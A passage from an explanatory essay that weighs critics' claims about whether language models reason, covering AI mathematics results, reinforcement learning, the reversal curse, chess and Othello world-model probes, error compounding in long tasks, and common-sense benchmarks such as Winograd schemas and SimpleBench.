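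Accumulated noise doesn't explain all of Apple's results. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. It also solved a 31-move version of that puzzle but failed an 11-move river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossings are rarer on the web. If so, the model failed because the puzzle was unfamiliar, as critics have argued.

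### What AI has proved since

Mistakes don't always pile up as they do in the table. If they did, no model could write a long proof. Someone writing a proof can go back, find a mistake and repair it, while Apple's simulator failed a whole solution for one wrong move. Mathematics problems therefore test something different from the puzzles, and models have done far better on them.

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems each year, so a model can't have memorised the solutions, though it will have seen many problems in the same style. AI models solved five of the six in 2025, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. In 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Solutions usually take a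 page or two and the organisers already know the answers, so these results are better evidence of ingenuity on unfamiliar problems than of research ability.

Research results followed in May 2026, when an OpenAI model found a counterexample to an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. His unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he had conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who read the model's full output, pointed out that most people who worked on the problem had believed Erdős and tried to prove him right. The model extended known techniques to disprove the conjecture, a direction they had neglected. Mathematicians then extracted the counterexample from the long transcript and rewrote it as a shorter proof.

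Marcus called the result "clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, but advised scepticism. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how the model worked or was trained. OpenAI also hadn't said how many prompts it had tried or how many had failed, so there was "a numerator but not a denominator". He quoted the computer scientist Cal Newport, who warned against generalising from mathematics and coding to other fields. Newport also observed, against the critics' case, that earlier systems for mathematical discovery surrounded a language model with elaborate software, while this one did the search in its chain of thought. Marcus reacted in much the same way to GPT-6 Astra's puzzle scores in September.

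In July, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced that an AI had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture says that a certain kind of polynomial map never sends two points to the same place. The counterexample is a map of this kind that sends three points to the same place. A counterexample can be very hard to find but easy to check, so the search suits a system that makes mistakes but can try many times. The mathematician Akhil Mathew told Roytburg that it was possible to verify the answer, but he would like someone to "tell a story" about why it is true.

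The next result came with a partial count of attempts, which Marcus had wanted. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes Claude's attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of a function connected to the prime numbers lie on one line. Claude first tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. In a second session, about 60 copies of the model worked for a day and a half, checking each other's arguments and running thousands of numerical tests. They did not prove the hypothesis, but they showed that at least 67.2% of these zeros lie on the line, up from the previous bound of 41.6%. The employee in charge was not a mathematician and mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going".

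The proof combined recent work by four mathematicians with a paper from 2000. Whether that counts as novel depends on how strict the standard is. Chollet originally complained that language models could not recombine what they knew, but this proof recombines existing work in a way the experts had missed.

Roytburg's article also quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who said in July that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, because models fill gaps with plausible-sounding text. In November, a researcher quoted on Willison's blog (2026) announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and reported having found it while working with Claude. According to the announcement, the method also settles the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and the proof has a formal version that a computer can check line by line. If the formal version passes that check, it would be much stronger evidence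 about sustained argument than a counterexample is, because a formal proof has no room for plausible filler. It would still be unclear how much of the proof came from the model, because the announcement describes joint work.

OpenAI released two more results that month, on what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, 2026). One is another counterexample, this time to a conjecture about short paths between the corners of high-dimensional shapes. The other is an efficient algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best solution under linear constraints. The number of arithmetic steps it takes doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. The algorithm is the more telling result because it has to work in every case, while a counterexample needs only one.

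The earlier failures are still real despite these achievements. A system can find a new proof and still make mistakes in long multiplication, much as a mathematician can. But the achievements make it very hard to defend the general claim that critics drew from those failures, which was that such models match patterns and cannot reason.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Much of the improvement since GPT-4 came from reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), describes it as the major new stage of training in 2025. The model learns by trial and error to break a problem into steps and to go back when something doesn't work, without anyone having to show it how to reason.

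This form of reinforcement learning favours attempts that score above the average for the same problem, so a model learns nothing from a problem it gets wrong on every attempt. This raises the question of whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to do anything it couldn't already do occasionally.

Researchers study this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p,

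pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

On a hypothetical test with two problems, a model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time before reinforcement learning. Afterwards it solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt at each, its average score rises from 16% to 47.5%. With 200 attempts at each, the original model has a 98% chance of solving the second problem at least once and averages about 99%, while the trained model cannot exceed 50%.

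*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found this kind of crossover in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given many attempts. The original models could already produce the reasoning that appeared in the trained models' answers. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning brings out abilities from pretraining and is limited by them. Distillation, which trains a model on the output of a stronger one, did add new ways of reasoning.

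Apple's study contains evidence on the other side. Reasoning models did better than their ordinary counterparts on the newer AIME mathematics problems and on puzzles of medium difficulty, although the two had similar pass@k scores on MATH-500, an older set of mathematics problems, when they used the same number of tokens. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its original abilities if the training problems follow a suitable order. This makes sense because a model that has mastered easier problems may get a few of the harder ones right, which gives it correct answers to learn from.

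The difference between adding an ability and bringing one out also becomes less meaningful as arguments get longer. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and the original model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of writing the whole proof is about 1 in 10³⁰, so in practice it never will. If training raises the success rate for each step to 99%, the chance becomes 37%. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but for someone who needs the proof, the model has gained a new ability.

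### Where no program can check the answer

Newport compared AI companies to a drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight, because their most impressive results come from mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check. Answers in many other kinds of work can't be checked so easily. A developer can have a model grade attempts against a written rubric, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but training then also rewards answers that only look good to the grader.

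Utsho and colleagues found that improvement on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others, even though a program could check the answers to all of them. GPT-6 Astra's success in unfamiliar games suggests that newer models transfer more of what they learn, but those games, like the puzzles, have clear goals and rules.

The same gap exists within mathematics. A computer can check a proof, but not whether a question is worth asking. In July, Buzzard called AI's attempts at asking questions "abysmal", saying the ones he had seen were boring, or obviously true or false. The November results came later, but they all answered questions that people had posed. This is a serious limit on what current training can produce, but it isn't much of an argument against the transformer, because any other network trained by the same method would also need something to check its answers.

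## Why do language models contradict themselves, and do they hold a stable model of the world?

In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, which anyone who knew the first fact could do. Critics consider contradictions like this more serious than ordinary mistakes because they suggest that the model has no single record of the facts behind its answers.

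### Facts that work in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3 on facts about invented people, so that it couldn't already know the answers. They trained it further on sentences such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", using 30 facts and 30 paraphrases of each. GPT-3 was right 96.7% of the time when a question gave the description and asked for the name, in the same order as the training sentences, but 0.1% of the time when a question gave the name and asked for the description.

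Another test used 1,000 real celebrities and their parents. GPT-4 named the parent 79% of the time when given the celebrity, but named the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent.

The likely cause is next-token prediction. Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A, written p(B|A), and nothing in that step directly raises p(A|B). Yet the rules of probability tie the two together:

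p(A|B) / p(A) = p(B|A) / p(B)

If knowing A makes B a thousand times more likely, knowing B must also make A a thousand times more likely. A database satisfies this automatically, because a program can search for the same row by name or by description. GPT-3 had in effect learned the association in only one direction.

When "A is B" is in the prompt, models can easily conclude that B is A, so the failure doesn't come from an inability to reason about identity.

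The reversal curse doesn't come from the transformer design either. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a transformer that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues kept the usual training objective but also trained on reversed text, with names left intact, and this greatly reduced the problem. They point out that more data alone is a poor solution, since most facts are rare and may appear in only one order however much text a developer collects.

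### Correct definitions, wrong examples

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that an exam can show whether a student understands a concept without testing every use of it, because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. A student who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question will reveal the mistake. The paper calls a small set of questions a keystone if a person can answer them correctly only by understanding the concept.

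A keystone is a valid test of a language model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. Otherwise a model can pass the test and still misunderstand the concept. The researchers call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly identified the word as not rhyming.

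They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still made many mistakes in using the concept:

| Task | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example (guessing gives 50%) | about 27% |
| Write an example that meets certain conditions | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 40% |

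Mancoridis and colleagues print 0.55 for the first task, because they use a scale on which guessing scores 1.

In another experiment, each model wrote an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then judged its own work in a separate query. GPT-4o's judgment contradicted what it had written 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Despite its consistency, R1 was no better than the ordinary models at using concepts correctly, and it got 52% of the editing tasks wrong.

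The researchers didn't give the test to people for comparison. They argue from examples that someone who understood the concepts wouldn't make such errors, but plenty of people can define a Shakespearean sonnet and would struggle to write one. The models date from early 2025 or before, so these rates are a poor guide to how models perform in late 2026. The broader point about exams doesn't depend on the rates. Melanie Mitchell makes a similar point in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), where she calls AI an "alien intelligence" and recommends the methods that psychologists use with babies and animals.

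Answers can also change when only the wording does. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating completely. The paper also tested it on pairs of clue sets that differed in wording but left the same arrangements possible. GPT-4's answers about which further statements were allowed matched in only 21% of the pairs.

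### Marcus's diagnosis

Marcus thinks errors like these share a cause, which is that language models, unlike most software, don't keep an explicit record of what they deal with. A video game stores the location of every character, and Alan Turing's 1949 chess program updated a model of the board after each move. Nobody can point to the place in a language model that stores all its information about a particular person, or to the procedure that updates that information.

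One of Marcus's examples is Harry Shearer, an American actor whom ChatGPT described as British. Shearer comes from Los Angeles, a fact given on his Wikipedia page and many other sites that the model had presumably trained on. Marcus argues that the model had broken these texts into small pieces and reconstructed an answer from them, so it might describe Shearer as British one day and American the next, depending on details of the prompt.

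His other example is chess. Besides the queen that jumped over a knight, he describes a game in which o3 tried to move a pawn that was shielding its king from attack. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3 to make illegal moves after only four and six moves. Marcus argues that a model can get through the opening by imitating recorded games, but soon reaches positions that nobody has played before. He says it then cannot determine which moves are legal, because it has no record of the board.

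These two examples need different remedies. A model could get Shearer's birthplace right by looking it up in an encyclopedia, but it has to keep track of a chessboard because the board changes with every move. Chess is therefore the better test of Marcus's diagnosis, and researchers have measured models' performance at it much more thoroughly.

### How often models make illegal moves

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, compared 500 common opening positions with 500 that followed ten random moves by each side and 500 with pieces scattered at random. They ran these models at the lowest reasoning settings available:

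| Illegal moves | Common openings | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Excluding replies that ran past the length limit, Claude's failure rate for scattered pieces was 54.3%. The rules of chess are the same in every position, so the increase in failures is good evidence that these models had not fully learned to apply them. Leela Chess Zero, which joins a neural network to a search program, made no illegal moves.

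Reasoning helped a lot. Pleiss and colleagues scored each move by how much it worsened the player's position, up to a maximum of 1,000 points, and gave every illegal move the full 1,000. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 averaged 299 points on scattered pieces. That means at most 30% of its moves were illegal, and the rate would be that high only if all its legal moves were perfect. With minimal reasoning, at least 70% were illegal. The same calculation for common openings gives a maximum of 1.2%.

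The prompts in this study described the whole board, so the models didn't have to remember where the pieces were, but they still failed to work out what the position allowed. Another record of the board would not have fixed that, because a stored model of the world only helps if the system uses it reliably. *LLM CHESS* (2025) similarly found that models sometimes chose an illegal move even with all the legal ones listed in their context window.

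Blindfold chess, in which a player has to remember the board, tests Marcus's claim more directly. In *ChessArena* (2025), o3 made illegal moves in 2.1% of its blindfold turns, and another 7.4% of its replies were unreadable. It clearly kept track of most of the board most of the time. But with illegal moves in 2.1% of turns, o3 would more likely than not make at least one in a game of 40 moves, while an experienced player can go years without one.

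The newest figures are from July 2026, in Claude's summary of the *ChessBench* (2026) leaderboard. The benchmark's score is the share of legal moves multiplied by the share of games without an illegal move. GPT-5.4 scored 0.915, GPT-5.5 0.890 and Claude Fable 5 0.764. Neither share can be lower than the product, so GPT-5.4 made an illegal move in at most 8.5% of its games and Fable 5 in at most 23.6%. These scores can't show whether the fault lies in the network or in its training, though the summary concludes that it is architectural. They also predate GPT-6 Astra and the other models released that autumn.

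### Reading a board inside a network

Chatbots make mistakes, but a transformer might still be able to learn to track a board with enough training. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested this with Othello, a game in which players place discs on a 64-square board and flip any opposing discs they trap between their own.

Researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only a list of squares, such as "E6", with no rules and no picture of a board. It predicted a legal next move 99.99% of the time. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The network still predicted legal moves 99.98% of the time.

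Li and colleagues then looked for a representation of the board inside the network with a probe, a small classifier that takes a vector from one of the layers and predicts whether a given square is empty, black or white. Their best probe misclassified only 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26% on a network with random weights, so training must have produced most of the information.

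A network might contain this information without using it, so they also altered it. If x is the internal vector, B′ is a board with one disc changed, and L measures how far the probe's reading is from B′, they repeatedly applied

x ← x − α ∂L(probe(x), B′)/∂x

until the probe read the altered board. The network then predicted moves that were legal on B′, including for boards that could not occur in a real game. It was therefore using its internal board to choose moves.

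The probe had needed an extra layer to read the board, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a simpler probe works if it looks for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board.

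*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reported a result for chess like the earlier one for Othello. Karvonen trained a transformer with 50 million weights on 16 million games people had played online. It made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and a simple probe identified the contents of 99.6% of squares. The paper appeared before Marcus called Othello the only solid result of this kind and said that, as far as he knew, nobody had managed it in a more complicated game.

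Karvonen also deleted a piece from the network's internal board while leaving the written record of the game unchanged. Without this edit, about 41% of the network's moves were legal on the board with the piece missing, and the illegal ones were usually moves of that piece. After the edit, 92% were legal. The edit sometimes blurred nearby pieces too, so the internal board doesn't keep squares as separate as a table in a program would.

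The network had also learned to estimate how good the players were. It beat a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish in 70% of normal games but only 17% of games that began with 20 random moves. When Karvonen added a vector that represents high skill, its win rate in the random-start games rose to 43%. The network may have estimated from the strange positions that the players were weak, and so predicted weak moves. Some of the poor play that critics find in unusual positions could have the same cause, though this wouldn't explain illegal moves.

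These experiments refute the claim that next-token prediction can't produce a model of the board. Karvonen's network is thousands of times smaller than a commercial chatbot, so a chatbot's illegal moves don't show that the transformer lacks a necessary part. But his network was trained only on chess, so the result doesn't show that a general model forms equally accurate records of people, places and events, which is what Marcus cares about.

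### A street map with impossible streets

A network can also pass these tests with a very poor model of its world. Vafa and Chen's team pointed out that predicting legal moves can be surprisingly easy. In a game of dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, a program that picks columns at random without tracking the board will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because the columns are rarely full.

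They proposed a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same place, the same sequences of turns should be possible after both. If they lead to different places, at least one sequence must be possible after one route but not the other. A network with an accurate map should get both cases right.

For the experiment, they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between taxi pickup and drop-off points in Manhattan, whose street network has 4,580 intersections in their data. Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with the street lengths varied to imitate traffic, and some from random wandering:

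| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Recognises the same place | Finds differences between places | Complete route is valid | Same, with 1% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 66% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 64% |
| Random | 100% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The first column is rounded, since no network was perfect. To create detours, the researchers occasionally replaced the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it had given the lowest probability. A taxi driver who knows the city would find another route. The network trained on shortest routes failed a third of the time when detours affected 1% of turns, and 94% of the time when they affected 10%.

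Vafa and colleagues also drew the maps that the networks' directions implied. Even the map from the network trained on random routes included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. They then added random errors to correct directions, at the same rate as the network's errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so occasional random errors couldn't explain the distortion.

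A probe had identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time in all three networks. This is an important warning about the Othello and chess results, because a network can encode the current location and still have a bad map of how places connect. When Vafa and colleagues applied their stricter test to Li and colleagues' Othello networks, the one trained on random games did well and the one trained on championship games did badly, although older tests had shown little difference between them.

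In both cases, random data produced a better model of the world than expert data. Good players and taxi drivers avoid most of the moves open to them, so their data contains few examples of the alternatives. The random datasets were also much larger, which probably helped. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the network trained on routes with traffic had 1.5 billion weights and ten times as much data as the network trained on plain shortest routes, and did no better on detours.

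### Orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict where the planets would be, and Newton later explained why with a law that also applies to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits would also learn something like Newton's law. They trained one on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly.

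They then trained the model a little further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law the model's predictions followed. The correct law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) for one sample of solar systems, and a different, equally meaningless formula for each of the other four.

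The comparison was somewhat unfair. A second model recovered the correct law, but it received the masses directly, while the transformer saw only positions. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, so the transformer had little chance of inferring the mass. Still, nothing in the transformer's answers suggests that it had found a general law, and it didn't need one to predict orbits.

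Vafa and colleagues also found that networks trained on Othello learned only about as much of the board as their training required. When the networks were trained to draw the board, the drawings often contained mistakes but allowed exactly the same moves as the real board. Four other designs had the same weakness as the transformer. On a simpler task, following an object along a row of up to five positions, the transformer did worse than the other four, all of which carry a running state forward. That is some evidence for the critics' view that the design matters, though it comes from small networks and an artificial task.

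### Do small errors doom long answers?

In talks since 2023, LeCun has made a more general argument for why language models should go wrong. He points out that a model writes one token at a time, with some chance e of a mistake at each step. As in the Tower of Hanoi calculation, the chance that n steps all succeed is (1 − e)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, 100 steps all succeed 37% of the time and 500 steps only 0.7% of the time. LeCun concludes that the problem can't be fixed without a major redesign.

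The calculation is correct, but it assumes that a model can never recover. Suppose instead that after a mistake the model has a chance r, at each later step, of noticing and repairing it. If Pₙ is the chance that everything is in order after n steps, then

Pₙ₊₁ = (1 − e)Pₙ + r(1 − Pₙ)

Over time this settles at r/(e + r), however long the answer is. With the same 1% error rate:

| Steps | No repair | 1% chance of repair per step | 10% chance of repair per step |
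|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% | 91% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 50% | 91% |

Over a long task, a limited ability to correct mistakes therefore helps more than a modest reduction in the error rate. Reasoning models gain some of this ability from reinforcement learning.

A model can repair a mistake only if it can detect and undo it. When code fails a test, the model can rewrite the code and run the test again. But a model that says Harry Shearer is British can't detect the mistake unless it looks him up, and an illegal chess move can end the game before the model can correct it. LeCun's formula still describes tasks like the last two quite well, and they include many of the critics' examples.

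### How long a task can models complete?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 it put this figure at just under an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, as in LeCun's formula, the 80% figure would be between 16 and 19 minutes, so the formula fits Claude's results fairly well.

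LeCun's formula fits the trend much less well if the error rate is assumed to be a fixed flaw of the design. METR found that the length of tasks models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and in November 2025 it estimated about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with a wide margin of error. By LeCun's formula, an increase from one hour to five means the risk of failure per minute fell by four-fifths, and developers achieved this while still using transformers.

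Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis went on for much longer. It shows what correcting mistakes can achieve in a field where they can be detected, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often this works.

Succeeding half the time isn't enough for most practical work. If the risk of failure is the same every minute, a model that completes half of all five-hour tasks will reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about four minutes or less.

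## Can common sense be learned without contact with the world?

Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and causes that people rarely state because everyone already has it. Few books mention that a wet towel is heavier than a dry one, or that a person's head goes with them when they walk into the kitchen. A system that learns mostly from text therefore seems poorly suited to learning such facts. Several critics have argued that it would need to see, touch or act on the things that words describe.

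### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of paired sentences. This is the best-known pair:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too small.

In the sentence with "big", "it" refers to the trophy, and in the sentence with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't help, because the two sentences have the same structure. The reader has to know that a thing fits inside another only if it is smaller. A program that always picks the noun mentioned first gets one sentence in each pair right, which is no better than guessing. Levesque called these pairs Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, who had published a similar one in 1972.

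AI systems took years to beat chance on the Winograd Schema Challenge, but then improved very quickly. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result, 57.1%, to 2018. A year later, a transformer with extra training on this kind of problem scored 90.1%. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, including Marcus, accepted that AI had beaten the test.

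*WinoGrande* (2019) was a much larger replacement, with about 44,000 sentences written by paid volunteers. Its makers filtered the sentences because a model might exploit accidental patterns in the wording. As *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) explains, they trained many very simple classifiers on a language model's vectors for the sentences, removed the sentences that more than 75% of the classifiers got right, and repeated this until 12,282 remained. People scored 94% and the best model in the original paper scored 79.1%, but Kocijan and colleagues note that models soon did well on the new test too.

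Filtering didn't remove all the shortcuts. *Back to Square One* (2021) tested for them by deleting both candidates from each sentence. Nobody can tell what is too big in "doesn't fit in because it is too big", so a model should get both halves of a pair right only 25% of the time, by chance. It scored 40% on the original schemas and 31% on WinoGrande. With the full sentences, requiring both halves to be right lowered scores by 10 to 13 points. *WinoWhat* (2025) found that language models also did worse on paraphrased WinoGrande sentences, though memorised test items explained little of the difference.

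In a conversation with Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell draws a comparison with Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans could answer only when he could see someone who knew the answer, because people unintentionally changed their posture at the right tap. No number of correct answers would have revealed this, so Pfungst had to change the conditions, much as the researchers did when they deleted the trophy and the suitcase. Mitchell recommends methods from research on babies and animals, which rely on such changes because the subjects can't explain themselves.

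So solving a test is weak evidence of common sense. But many people had predicted that programs trained on text would do little better than chance on Winograd schemas, and solving them is good evidence against that prediction.

### Trick questions and photographs

SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions meant to be easy for people and misleading for language models. In one of its public examples, Beth puts several batches of ice cubes into a frying pan while it is frying an egg. The question gives an average and asks how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The answer is zero because the ice has melted, though the question looks like an algebra problem.

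People averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro led in November 2025 with 76.4%. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's record of the leaderboard on 8 September, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%. By 21 November, SimpleBench's makers had crossed out the claim on their website that people beat every model.

The human figure is based on only 225 answers, 25 from each of nine people, which gives a standard error of at least 2.5 points. Fable 5.1's lead of 2.9 points could easily be chance, so it is safer to call this a tie.

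Questions about pictures give a very different result. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) describes a test of 522 questions about photographs and short videos, which the company built with Scale AI. The questions cover things a scene implies but doesn't show directly, such as whether two more books would fit on a shelf or which way the wind is blowing, judging by a flag.

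| Test | People | Best model tested | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleBench (text) | 83.7% | Claude Fable 5.1, 86.6% | September |
| Sixth Sense, photographs | 94.1% | GPT-6 Astra, 55.6% | October |
| Sixth Sense, videos | 91.9% | GPT-6 Astra, 51.1% | October |

Elorian builds visual-reasoning models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that others are bad at this, but the gap is too large to dismiss. In one example, three leading models answered on every attempt that the wind was blowing from right to left across the frame, when the flag was blowing towards the camera. However, scores are rising fast, with Claude Opus 5, from July, getting 30.5% overall and Opus 5.5 getting 44.6%.

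It isn't clear how much of the gap is about common sense. A model that sees a taut chain as slack will get a question about forces wrong even if it understands forces. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, found some support for misperception as an explanation. They gave models 544 elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam. The top five models got 96% to 98% right per attempt, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a task. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. Only 16 of the tasks were about everyday physics, so the study can't settle the matter. Describing the Sixth Sense scenes in words and asking the same questions again could give a clearer answer.

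### Can words get their meaning from other words?

The philosophical version of the critics' argument doesn't depend on scores. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad concluded that a system must connect at least some of its symbols to the things they refer to through the senses, a connection called grounding.

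Not every word needs its own connection to the world. In Harnad's example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes. That person can then recognise a zebra the first time they see one.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the idea to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They defined form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between those forms and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They argued that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning, because its data never includes what speakers intend to communicate.

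In their illustration, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows nothing about the islands, but it is so good at statistics that it can eventually cut the cable and impersonate one of the two people. Small talk goes well. Then the other person describes a newly invented coconut catapult and asks how it worked out, and the octopus has no idea what rope or coconuts are. Finally, the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with some sticks, and the octopus can't help.

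Any current chatbot can give sensible advice about bears, partly because it has trained on text from the web, which contains plenty of such advice. The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment had heard only two people chatting. Bender and Koller can reply that their claim was about meaning, and that good advice doesn't prove the model knows what "bear" refers to. They may be right, but then their argument no longer predicts anything the model will get wrong, which makes it much less useful to someone who wants to know what current AI lacks.

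A more interesting reply is that text carries much of the world's structure because people write about the world. For example, writers mention Paris together with Versailles far more often than with Lima. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark fed place names to Llama 2, a model trained on text, and found that a simple linear probe could read approximate latitudes and longitudes from its internal vectors. The model had clearly learned a rough map of the Earth from text alone, although, as with the Manhattan street maps, a successful probe doesn't guarantee that the model reasons well with the information.

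Bender and Koller's argument also applies only to systems that learn purely from form, and few leading models now do. Developers train them on images, and often on audio and video too, so the word "zebra" comes with photographs of zebras. Reinforcement learning on code gives a model another kind of contact, since a program passes or fails its tests regardless of how the surrounding text describes it. Harnad allows some words to borrow their grounding from others, so this contact could be enough to ground a great many words. Models may still not learn the right things from pictures, and the Sixth Sense scores suggest that so far they often don't.

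### LeCun's arithmetic

LeCun's objection to learning from text is more practical than philosophical. He often compares the data that reaches a four-year-old through the eyes with the data that goes into a language model. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two optic nerves have about two million fibres, each carrying roughly one byte per second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 1 byte ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

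For the language model, he assumes 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each:

3 × 10¹³ tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

The totals are nearly equal, but a person reading eight hours a day would need over 400,000 years to read the text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens come to about the same amount. In an early 2024 version of the comparison, LeCun assumed ten bytes per fibre and a smaller model, which gave the child about 50 times as much data as the model. The ratio depends too much on its assumptions to be strong evidence, but LeCun needs only the modest conclusion that four years of looking supply as much raw data as nearly everything people have written, and that most of it is about things nobody writes down.

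One objection is that video is extremely repetitive. One second of a room looks much like the next, so most of those bytes add no new information. LeCun answers that the repetition is useful, because a learner can only discover regularities in data that contains them.

People who are blind from birth are a harder case for him, because they develop plenty of common sense without any of the data in his calculation. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, found that blind people even reason about colour much as sighted people do, expecting two lemons to be more likely than two cars to share a colour. They must have learned this largely from language. Blind children show that common sense doesn't depend on large amounts of visual data, but they also touch and move things, so they are not evidence that text alone is enough.

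### Why predict representations?

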